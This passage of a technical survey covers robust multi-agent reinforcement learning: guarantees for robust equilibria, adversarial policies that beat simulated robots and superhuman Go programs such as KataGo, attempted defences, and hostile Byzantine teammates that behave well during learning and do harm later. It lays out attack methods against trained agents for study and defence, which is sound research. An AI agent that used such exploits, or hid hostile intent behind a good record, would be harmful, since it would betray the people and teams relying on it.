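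In a game, a cautious learner needs a low estimate of what each agent gets by following the joint policy and a high estimate of what that agent could get by deviating, because underestimating every value can hide a profitable deviation. The multi-agent algorithm of Blanchet and colleagues finds an approximate robust Nash equilibrium by minimising a surrogate objective based on a generalised form of double pessimism.

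The dataset has to cover the equilibrium and every policy one agent could switch to while the others keep to the equilibrium. In chicken, suppose the equilibrium is that the row driver swerves and the column driver goes straight. Checking it requires data on that outcome, on both drivers going straight and on both swerving. Data on the fourth outcome isn't needed, because both drivers would have to deviate at once to reach it. With ten agents, five actions each and an equilibrium without randomisation, only 41 of the almost ten million joint actions in a state are relevant.

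Blanchet and colleagues call their condition robust unilateral coverage. It must hold under the perturbed models too, so the data must include the states to which nature could drive the agents. If the condition holds, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ recorded trajectories, multiplied by a factor that grows as coverage gets worse. This factor can be huge. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, point out that if the dataset samples joint actions uniformly, the factor again includes the product of the agents' action counts. A dataset concentrated on the 41 relevant joint actions would avoid this, but nobody knows which those are before finding the equilibrium.

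### States that the agents never visit

Online learners can improve their own coverage by exploring. Researchers usually measure their progress by regret, which adds up, over $K$ episodes, the most that any agent could gain in robust value by deviating from that episode's joint policy $\pi^k$:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^k,\,\sigma_i}(s_1^k) - V_i^{\pi^k,\,\sigma_i}(s_1^k)\right].$$

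If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average gap falls towards zero and the policies approach a robust equilibrium.

An agent can't learn by exploration how to act in a state that the nominal environment never reaches. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the first always leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each of the nine remaining steps. In another state, one of two actions gives 0.5 per step and the other gives nothing. If the first transition has a TV radius of 0.1, the worst-case transition leads to this other state with probability 0.1, and a wrong choice there lowers the robust value by $0.1 \cdot 4.5 = 0.45$. Because the agent trains in the nominal environment and never sees this state, it can only guess which action is better, and it loses an average of 0.225 in robust value per episode however long it trains.

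This problem is called support shift. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, proved that it can force regret of order $\sigma HK$ in a two-player game with radius $\sigma$ and horizon $H$. Farhat and colleagues proved a corresponding lower bound of order $\sigma K \min\{H, \prod_i A_i\}$, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. A simulator avoids the problem because the learner can query the hidden state directly.

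The regret in these results doesn't measure the agents' losses during training. In the example, they collect the full reward in every training episode. Low robust regret therefore doesn't mean that training was safe, although Farhat and colleagues give the dangers of careless exploration as part of their motivation.

### Assuming that the worst outcome is a known failure

The usual way to handle support shift is to assume a failure state, such as a destroyed robot, that gives zero reward and that the agents can never leave. Because rewards are never negative, no state is worse. Nature therefore cannot do more harm by sending the agents anywhere else, and the failure state's value is already known to be zero.

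In the earlier example with states worth 10, 6 and 0, nature moved a tenth of the probability from the best state to the worst. The remaining nine tenths, rescaled to add up to one, form a distribution $\tilde p$ over outcomes that the agents can observe in training. If the lowest value is zero, the worst case is

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\sigma}\sum_{s'} q(s')u(s') = (1-\sigma)\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s')u(s'),$$

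which is $0.9 \cdot 6.44 = 5.8$, as before. (Zheng and Lin print $\sigma$ in place of $1-\sigma$, which would make every value zero when there is no uncertainty.)

They argue that the assumption is harmless because adding an isolated failure state to a game leaves its nominal values unchanged, but the addition does change the robust values. If a joint action leads to states worth 10 and 5 with equal probability, a TV radius of 0.1 lowers its value from 7.5 to 7. With a failure state worth 0 available, the value falls to 6.5. The agents learn to prepare for sudden failure, but not how to act in an unfamiliar state where a good choice could still save them.

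Kullback-Leibler (KL) sets need no such assumption because, as explained earlier, they exclude any outcome with zero nominal probability.

### Decentralised learning with very small uncertainty sets

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty*, wanted each agent to learn separately. Their method extends V-learning, in which an agent estimates a value for each state instead of each joint action. When agent $i$ visits state $s$ at step $h$, it updates

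$$V_{i,h}(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V_{i,h}(s) + \alpha\left[r_i + \hat{\mathcal T}(V_{i,h+1}) + \beta\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, $\hat{\mathcal T}$ estimates the robust backup, and $\beta$ is a bonus that compensates for limited data. The agent also passes its reward plus the estimated backup to a bandit algorithm that, like EXP3-IX, uses only the payoff of the action taken. The final joint policy mixes policies from past episodes and is an approximate robust correlated equilibrium. Learning it takes about $SA_*^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy, and $A_*$ is the largest individual action count, which appears in place of the product of all the action counts.

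The guarantee covers only very small uncertainty sets, with a diameter of at most $\varepsilon/(SH^2)$, or up to $p_{\min}/H$ with $1/p_{\min}^2$ times as many episodes. Ma and colleagues define $p_{\min}$ as the smallest probability of visiting any state at any step of any episode. With 100 states, at least one has a probability of 0.01 or less at each step, so $p_{\min}/H$ is at most 0.001 in a ten-step game. Some later papers instead describe $p_{\min}$ as the smallest positive transition probability.

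Even that figure may be generous. As printed, the definition of the diameter compares next-state distributions after different joint actions, so the diameter would be large whenever the choice of action strongly affects the next state, even with no uncertainty. Ma and colleagues' formula for contamination sets doesn't have this property, so they probably meant to compare models for the same joint action.

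The method also needs an accurate estimate of the robust backup. An agent can compute one from the observed next state and its own value table when the uncertainty sets are contamination sets. For KL sets, Ma and colleagues assume the agent already knows the nominal probabilities, which are much of what an online learner has to learn.

### Optimism about what is unknown

Farhat and colleagues dropped the limit on the radius and the need for a ready-made estimate. Their algorithm, MORNAVI, learns centrally. It is pessimistic about how the deployed environment may differ from the nominal one, but optimistic about joint actions the agents have rarely tried.

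Before each episode, the algorithm estimates the nominal model $\hat P$ from all the transitions so far. It then works backwards and computes an upper and a lower estimate for every agent, state and joint action:

$$\overline Q_i = \min\left\{r_i + \mathcal T_{\sigma_i}(\hat P, \overline V_i) + \beta,\ H\right\}, \qquad \underline Q_i = \max\left\{r_i + \mathcal T_{\sigma_i}(\hat P, \underline V_i) - \beta,\ 0\right\}.$$

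The bonus $\beta$ is large for joint actions with few visits and shrinks as data accumulate, so a rarely tried joint action looks attractive until the agents have tried it often enough. In each state, the algorithm finds a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the one-shot game defined by the upper estimates. The agents play the resulting policy for one episode, and the algorithm adds their observations to its data. The lower estimates help to set the bonus but do not directly affect which actions the agents take.

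For TV sets with failure states, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{D H^2 S K \prod_i A_i}, \qquad D = \min\left\{H, \frac{1}{\min_i\sigma_i}\right\},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. This corresponds to $DH^3S\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, the same bound that Shi and colleagues give for DR-NVI with a simulator. So once the failure-state assumption has removed the hidden states, having to reach states through play adds nothing to the order of the bound. (One term of the printed bonus looks like a misprint. It shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ visits, and adding it up over the episodes would give more regret than the theorem allows. A term that shrinks as $1/N$ would fit.)

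The amount of data is still large. With two agents, five actions each, 100 states, ten steps, a radius of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 125 million episodes, which would take about 240 years at one minute each. For KL sets, the bound on the number of transitions contains the factor $\exp(2H^2)$, which is about $7 \times 10^{86}$ for ten steps. Farhat and colleagues write that such factors cause no serious problems for moderate horizons, but this is plausible only for the alternative they mention, which replaces the exponential with the inverse of the smallest positive transition probability.

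They also proved that regret of order $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$ can be unavoidable even without support shift. They suggest that every robust learner may need data on all joint actions, because it must know the whole model to find the worst case. Wang's algorithm is a counterexample when a simulator is available, since it finds a robust CCE without estimating the whole model. The lower bound is also stated for Nash equilibria, which can require exponentially many samples even in ordinary games. It is therefore still open, for standard TV sets, whether agents can learn a robust CCE online without a dependence on the product of the action counts.

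### Large state spaces

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless when the state is a camera image or a continuous position. Zheng and Lin assume that every next-state distribution is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions, with known weights that depend on the state and the joint action. For example, a vehicle's next position might be a mixture of a good-grip and a poor-grip distribution, weighted by temperature and speed. The learner estimates the effect of these $d$ components by regression. Each component may shift within a TV ball, and the worst version of "poor grip" is the same wherever that component appears. This partly addresses the objection that rectangular sets ignore links between states.

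DR-CCE-LSI again adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions and solves a one-shot game in each state. However, two games with almost identical payoffs can each have a single CCE, with values that differ by 1 or more. To keep small estimation errors from causing such large changes, the algorithm rounds the payoffs to a nearby entry in a fixed list before solving the game.

The resulting regret is of order $dHD\sqrt K$, but the conditions are demanding. The lowest value must be zero. Zheng and Lin also found a process with only three states, two actions and two steps in which the sum of the bonuses grows in proportion to $K$, which makes the bound useless. To exclude such cases, they require well-behaved features and a continuous next-state distribution. No game with finitely many states satisfies the second requirement. The failure state they suggest adding violates it too, because an agent there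 stays put with certainty.

The number of components, $d$, can also grow with the product of the action counts. Representing an arbitrary finite game with 100 states and ten agents with five actions each requires a $d$ of almost a billion. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* gives each agent its own features, which describe only its own action and the average effect of the others, so the same game needs only $d = 500$. The method's fictitious uncertainty sets surround that average. With a simulator, it finds a robust CCE from about $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, and each agent queries at most $d(d+1)/2$ combinations of a state and its own action, even if there are infinitely many states.

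The paper's online version handles support shift by training the agents in perturbed environments. This requires an environment that can apply the worst transitions in the uncertainty set for any given value estimate. The agents spend the early part of an episode in this adversarial environment to reach the states that matter in the worst case, then take one step in the nominal environment to learn about it. The regret over $T$ rounds is of order $dA_*H^2\sqrt T$, but each round takes more than one episode because the algorithm collects separate batches of trajectories for each agent and step.

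The paper defends this arrangement by pointing to robotics and autonomous driving, where engineers already train agents under deliberately difficult conditions. But choosing a difficult friction setting is much easier than producing the exact worst case in a set centred on an unknown model, which would require something close to a simulator.

### General function approximation in zero-sum games

Neural networks do not fit the linear assumption. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) allows a general class of value functions, but only for two players with a shared payoff. The first player maximises it, and both the second player and nature minimise it. One example is a defender facing an attacker while equipment may fail. The attacker does not guard against model errors, so the game stays zero-sum and each one-shot game is easy to solve.

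The algorithm keeps every candidate value function that roughly satisfies the robust Bellman equation on the observed data, and plays according to the most optimistic one. In a small fraction of episodes, one player instead plays its best response to the other, which generates data on deviations. The general theorem gives regret of order $\sqrt K$ if, among other things, the function class contains the robust backup of each of its members and the training data cover the states that matter in the worst case. These are strong assumptions, and the theorem also assumes that the estimation steps succeed. For linear classes, Zhou and Wei prove more of the steps, but regret rises to order $K^{2/3}$ when only the best-response episodes provide this coverage.

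Their regret compares the first player's value with the value of the game. As they acknowledge, low regret therefore does not show that the players are near an equilibrium. Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads. The row player wins 1 every round, which is more than the game's value of zero, so the regret is negative. But the column player could gain 2 per round by switching to tails.

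### Learning one equilibrium with high confidence

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, aim to guarantee the quality of the final result instead of bounding regret. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the output is within a chosen error with a chosen probability. A central learner controls both players and maintains a confidence set for each transition. It directs the players towards state and joint-action pairs with too little data, and stops when the confidence sets are small enough.

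"Robust" has a different meaning here. The uncertainty set covers only sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate, so the result is an equilibrium of the training environment. It gives no protection if the deployed environment differs. The equilibrium also has to hold under every model in the set, whereas in a robust Markov game each agent compares its policies by their separate worst cases.

The algorithm returns an approximate Nash equilibrium whose total payoff is close to that of the best exact one, if an exact one exists. If none exists, the algorithm may certify that. Games with no exact equilibrium can arise when the aim is to reach a target and there is no discounting. In Hide-or-run, for example, one player wants to get home without being hit by an opponent who has a single snowball. If the player runs with probability 0.01 in each round, the chance of getting home is at least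 99%, and any smaller positive probability is better still. But a player who never runs never gets home, so there is no best strategy.

The algorithm needs about $R_{\max}^2H^4S^2A/(p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the players' chance of reaching the relevant state and joint action that are hardest to reach, when they try to. The players must also know the rewards and which transitions are possible. With rewards of at most 1, 100 states, ten steps and an accuracy of 0.1, the stopping rule requires more than 500 million visits to every relevant state and joint action.

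### How the guarantees compare

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. $A_*$ is the largest number of actions any single agent has, and $D$ is defined as in the bound for MORNAVI.

| Work | Data | Main assumptions | Target | Bound | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | $n$ recorded trajectories | Data cover single-agent deviations under perturbed models | Robust Nash | Error of order $1/\sqrt n$, times a coverage factor | None |
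| Ma and colleagues | Online, decentralised | Tiny uncertainty sets, accurate robust backups | Robust correlated | $SA_*^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | None |
| Farhat and colleagues | Online, centralised | Failure states for TV sets | Robust Nash, correlated or CCE | Regret $\sqrt{DH^2SK\prod_i A_i}$ for TV | None in the main text |
| Zheng and Lin | Online, centralised | Linear mixtures, lowest value zero, continuous transitions | Robust CCE | Regret $dHD\sqrt K$ | One game with five states |
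| *Taming the Curses of Multiagency* | Simulator, or online with adversarial environments | Features for each agent, fictitious TV sets | Robust CCE | $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples, or regret $dA_*H^2\sqrt T$ | None |
| Zhou and Wei | Online, centralised | Two players, shared payoff, suitable function class and coverage | Robust value for the first player | Regret between $\sqrt K$ and $K^{2/3}$ | Small artificial games |
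| He and Parker | Online, centralised | Two players, known rewards and possible transitions, reachable pairs | Nash in the training environment | $R_{\max}^2H^4S^2A/(p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories | Six benchmark games |

Later papers disagree about how the bound of Blanchet and colleagues depends on the size of a finite game. Farhat and colleagues give a factor of $S^2\prod_i A_i$ for total variation (TV) uncertainty sets, while *Taming the Curses of Multiagency* gives $S^4(\prod_i A_i)^3$. With 100 states and 25 joint actions, the second factor is about six million times the first. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency* also lists the method of Blanchet and colleagues among those that use a simulator.

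All the reported experiments use test games. Zheng and Lin's game has two players and three steps, and their regret bound does not cover it because its state space is finite. Their robust policy lost less reward than a non-robust one as the chance of entering the failure state rose. Zhou and Wei found a smaller benefit. After 5,000 episodes, their method earned an average of 0.239 in the deployed game, compared with 0.230 for a baseline that appears to be the same method with a radius of zero. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.001 to 0.018, and with another setting of the method it includes zero.

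## What can one hostile agent do to trained agents?

The guarantees for robust equilibria cover errors in the model, but they assume that the other agents follow the joint policy. An attacker who controls one of those agents breaks that assumption. The hostile agent's ordinary moves can be enough to make the victim fail, without the attacker tampering with the victim's software or sensors. An adversarial policy is one trained to cause such failures in a victim whose own policy is fixed.

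### Training against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the method for two-player zero-sum games. The attacker freezes the victim's policy $\pi_v$, so that it no longer learns, and treats the victim as part of the environment. If the adversary takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of the next state $s'$ is

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_v(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

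where $b$ is the victim's action. The adversary now faces an ordinary Markov decision process, so the attacker can use a single-agent learning algorithm. The attacker needs to know neither $P$ nor the inner workings of $\pi_v$, only how to play many episodes against the victim. Gleave and colleagues gave the adversary a positive reward at the end of an episode it won and a negative one if it lost or tied.

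### Robot contests

They tested the method in four contests between simulated robots. Bansal and colleagues (2018) had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million time steps by self-play, in which each robot played against older versions of its opponent. Each robot observed its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

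In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed contorted on the ground, and the runner fell without touching it.

In sumo, a robot loses if it falls first, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of cases, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time against two other victims, less often than normal opponents did.

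To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They kept the same blockers. The table gives the blockers' win rates.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner cannot see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse against a normal blocker when it could not see the blocker. But the same change made it almost immune to the adversary, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way.

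The adversary found particular unfamiliar positions that made the victim fail, and their strangeness alone does not fully explain the failure. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. Random movement also made activity in the victim's network almost as unusual as the adversary did.

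The attack worked poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what they observe. It takes 24 numbers to describe a humanoid opponent's joint positions, but only 15 for a four-legged robot. This comparison is weak evidence for their explanation because a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple.

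Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining. Confusing the runner was no longer enough, so the new adversary lay on the ground and tripped it.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so a more capable victim might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. The number of visits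 measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Like KataGo, their adversary searched ahead, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so the attackers first trained theirs against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved.

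The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Under the rules KataGo had trained on, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them. The adversary then passed too, ending the game and winning on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

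Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a very different adversary. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 100% | 1,048 |
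| 4,096 | Patched | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | Original | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Original | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | Original | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits is imprecise, since 50 games leave a 95% interval from about 58% to 84%, but the extra search clearly did not remove KataGo's weakness. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary still loses to human amateurs, so it did not beat KataGo by being good at Go.

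Against two other superhuman programs, with no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games (Leela Zero) and 3.5% (ELF OpenGo). These rates are low, but any wins by such a weak player are surprising. People used the strategy against other programs much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played the ring attack without computer help. According to *Human games*, the project's online collection of these games, he won 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo-based bot on a public server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

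### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to resist ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which one was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the repaired networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

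In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo versions and built two defences of their own. In the first, the victim trained until it could beat the latest adversary, the adversary then trained against the improved victim, and the cycle repeated for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The table shows the results of adversaries trained against each finished defence.

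| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring attack. The exception, which won 91% of its games, found a new trick that got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board kept it from capturing back. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

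The arms race made attacks harder. The final victim beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits had used about a quarter as much compute as the victim. But the defence didn't generalise well. To a human player, the new ring attacks looked much like the old ones and were no harder to stop. Yet each variation could defeat a program trained on the others.

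Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's measured probability of success was 70.44% for an ordinary network and 23.91% for this one. However, a fixed set of games only tests resistance to a known attack, and the defences that Tseng and colleagues broke had also passed that kind of test. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on human games, so the ordinary network's high figure suggests that a program can acquire the weakness without self-play.

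KataGo now has transformer networks too. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary play, where Tseng and colleagues' transformer was also strong, but their transformer lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

### Why good average results hide the weakness

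A policy's exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and what the policy gets against its worst opponent:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_v) = V^* - \min_{\pi_\alpha} V(\pi_v, \pi_\alpha).$$

Here $V^*$ is the payoff that perfect play guarantees the victim. A trained adversary gives a lower bound on this gap, since another opponent might reduce the victim's payoff further. If both players take each colour equally often, perfect play in Go guarantees an average score of 50%. KataGo won only 2.7% of games against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

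An agent's average win rate against ordinary opponents may not reveal such a gap. Suppose a blind spot decides one ordinary game in a million, but an adversary can steer every game into it. The adversary would win every game, yet removing the blind spot would raise the agent's average win rate against ordinary opponents by at most 0.0001 percentage points. No realistic evaluation would detect that change, and the agent would see hardly any examples of the blind spot in training.

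Another problem with self-play is that the opponent shares the victim's blind spots. If neither copy of a Go program understands rings of stones, neither will attack one deliberately, and mistakes in defending them will go unpunished. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, breaks even on average against a copy of itself but loses an average of 0.1 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

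Idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where, in a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit either player's strategy. The robot results show that actual training had not reached one. If the runner and the normal blocker had been in equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more than 47% of the time against that runner.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the victim than a successful one. In the nine-round arms race, three adversaries did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat, which made those victims look robust. The final adversary beat every victim, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

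Both Go teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents. One well-known method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds such a population by repeatedly adding a policy trained to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. In a test on another two-player game, reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the highest-rated PSRO policy was frozen and an exploiter was trained against it. The exploiter succeeded 97% of the time on one side and 88% on the other. This result may not carry over to Go, but it shows that training against a population does not by itself ensure robustness.

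### When the hostile agent is a teammate

In a zero-sum game, perfect play guarantees the victim at least the value of the game against any opponent, which gives a clear standard for judging its play. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, so Gleave and colleagues left them out, noting that even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving.

In the three-action coordination game described earlier, agents that have learned to choose the first action share 10, but a hostile partner can turn this into −20 by switching to the second. An honest agent can guarantee 0 by choosing the third action, and no policy guarantees more. So 10 of the 30 points lost are unavoidable with a hostile partner, and the other 20 come from relying on that partner. A large loss under attack therefore doesn't prove that the team trained badly.

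Researchers have attacked trained teams in two main ways. Lin and colleagues (2020) attacked a cooperative team through a single member. Adversarial minority influence, an attack published in 2025, uses one hostile agent to steer the others into joint behaviour that harms the team. Such an agent can do far more damage than its own actions would cause directly because, as in the robot contests, most of the harm comes from the victims' learned responses. For instance, if robots have learned to regroup around a teammate, a hostile teammate could draw the whole team away from the target by walking away from it.

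Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, cite several studies in which one compromised teammate severely degraded state-of-the-art cooperative policies. Their own work is a theoretical study of a setting where a central planner announces a joint action, and an unknown, fixed group of Byzantine agents may replace its part of that action before the team carries it out. The planner sees the resulting reward and state, but not who deviated or how.

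Sun and Wang prove that this is exactly a robust decision problem. For each state and planned action, the uncertainty set contains every outcome distribution the hostile agents could cause, and all mixtures of these distributions. If the hostile agents see the planned action before they act, the set is state-action rectangular, and the planner gains nothing by randomising. If they don't see it, the set is only state-wise rectangular, and the planner may need to randomise.

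A hostile agent can do much more damage if it knows the team's plan. Suppose two robots earn 1 if they go to the same one of two doors and 0 otherwise. If one robot is hostile and knows which door its partner will choose, it goes to the other door and the team earns 0. But if the planner picks the partner's door by tossing a coin and the hostile robot doesn't know the result, it can only guess, and the team earns 0.5 on average.

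A hostile teammate may also behave well during learning and do harm later. Suppose a team can send one robot, which earns 0.5 for certain, or two, which earns 1 if the second robot helps. In a harmless version of the task, sending both always earns 1. In a dangerous version, the second robot can reduce the reward to 0. If a compromised second robot always helps during learning, the records from the two versions are identical, so the learner can't tell which version it faces. Sending both robots guarantees 0.5 less than the best choice in the dangerous version, as does sending one in the harmless version. The learner's average shortfall is therefore at least 0.25 per episode in one of the versions, whatever it does and however long it learns. Sun and Wang prove a general result of this kind, so a learner cannot conclude from a teammate's good record that the teammate is safe.

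### Is the attacker's access realistic?

These attacks assume a victim that never changes and an attacker who can practise against it without limit. Gleave and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining can't introduce new faults, but this practice also gives an attacker a fixed target.

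Unlimited practice against the victim is a stronger assumption. At ten steps per second, the 20 million steps used in the robot contests would take about 23 days of continuous interaction with a physical machine, and the operator would probably notice. A realistic attacker therefore needs a private copy of the victim or a close imitation. Anyone can download KataGo, but a proprietary vehicle controller might be very hard to obtain or imitate.

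The Go attacks also depended heavily on access to the victim. The adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games won only 6.1% against Leela Zero, which it had never practised against. A later adversary won 81% of games against the victim of the nine-round arms race when it could consult the victim's network during play, and 13% when it played without search. Restricting access would have stopped most of these automated attacks.

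Keeping a network secret is a weak defence if the system resembles a public one. Once someone with full access to the public system has found a weakness, others can exploit it in similar systems with very little access. Pelrine, for example, learned the ring attack from game records and used it against Go programs whose networks he could not query during play.

For teams, the most demanding assumption is that the attacker already controls a member. An opponent can join a game by signing up, but a team's attacker has to be an insider or break into an existing agent. Sun and Wang's strongest attacker must also see the joint plan before acting. This is plausible if a central planner sends every agent the full plan, but less so if each agent receives only its own instructions.

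## How can a team be trained to withstand a hostile member?

Trained teams fail against a hostile member partly because their training didn't include one. Designers can add hostile agents to the training episodes, but a team trained to guard against betrayal may stop cooperating even when all its members are honest. How much cooperation the team loses depends on how many hostile agents the designers assume, how often these agents act, and whether the others can learn to recognise them.

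### Suspecting every partner

M3DDPG, which Li, Wu and colleagues published in 2019, is a variant of MADDPG for continuous actions such as a steering angle. When it updates agent $i$'s value estimate, it assumes that every other agent's next action will be off by up to $\epsilon$ in whatever direction hurts agent $i$ most. The learning target is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{\|\delta_j\| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } j \ne i} Q_i\big(s',\, a_i',\, \mathbf a_{-i}' + \boldsymbol\delta_{-i}\big).$$

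A single gradient step gives an approximate minimum, which keeps training fast.

Planning for the worst case would end cooperation if the other agents could do anything at all. Suppose an agent can either do a solo task worth 4 or join a shared task worth 10 if its partner helps and 0 if the partner defects. If the partner is hostile with probability $p$, joining is worth $10(1-p)$ on average, which is more than 4 whenever $p$ is below 60%. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores $p$ and always works alone. If one partner in a hundred is hostile, that agent earns 5.9 less per round on average than it would by joining.

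Caution becomes more reasonable as the team grows. If the joint task needs all ten members, and each of an agent's nine partners independently has a 10% chance of being hostile, the probability that all nine help is only 39%, which makes the solo task slightly better.

M3DDPG limits how much an agent distrusts its partners by keeping $\epsilon$, the largest harmful change it assumes in a partner's action, small. Suppose a partner chooses an effort between 0 and 1, the joint task is worth ten times that effort, and working alone is worth 4. If the partner makes a full effort and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent expects at least 9 from the joint task, so it joins. Above $\epsilon = 0.6$, the worst case falls below 4 and the agent works alone. A smaller $\epsilon$ preserves cooperation but leaves the agent unprepared for a partner that makes no effort.

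Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem when they used M3DDPG as a baseline in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. With a large $\epsilon$, M3DDPG could not learn their cooperative tasks, so they chose the largest value that still allowed full cooperation, 0.1 in two tasks and 0.01 in the third. MADDPG and M3DDPG teams were then easy to mislead. In one simulated battle, a hostile unit moved away and drew two teammates after it, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. Li and colleagues had to adapt M3DDPG to discrete actions for these tests, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

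### Hidden types and beliefs

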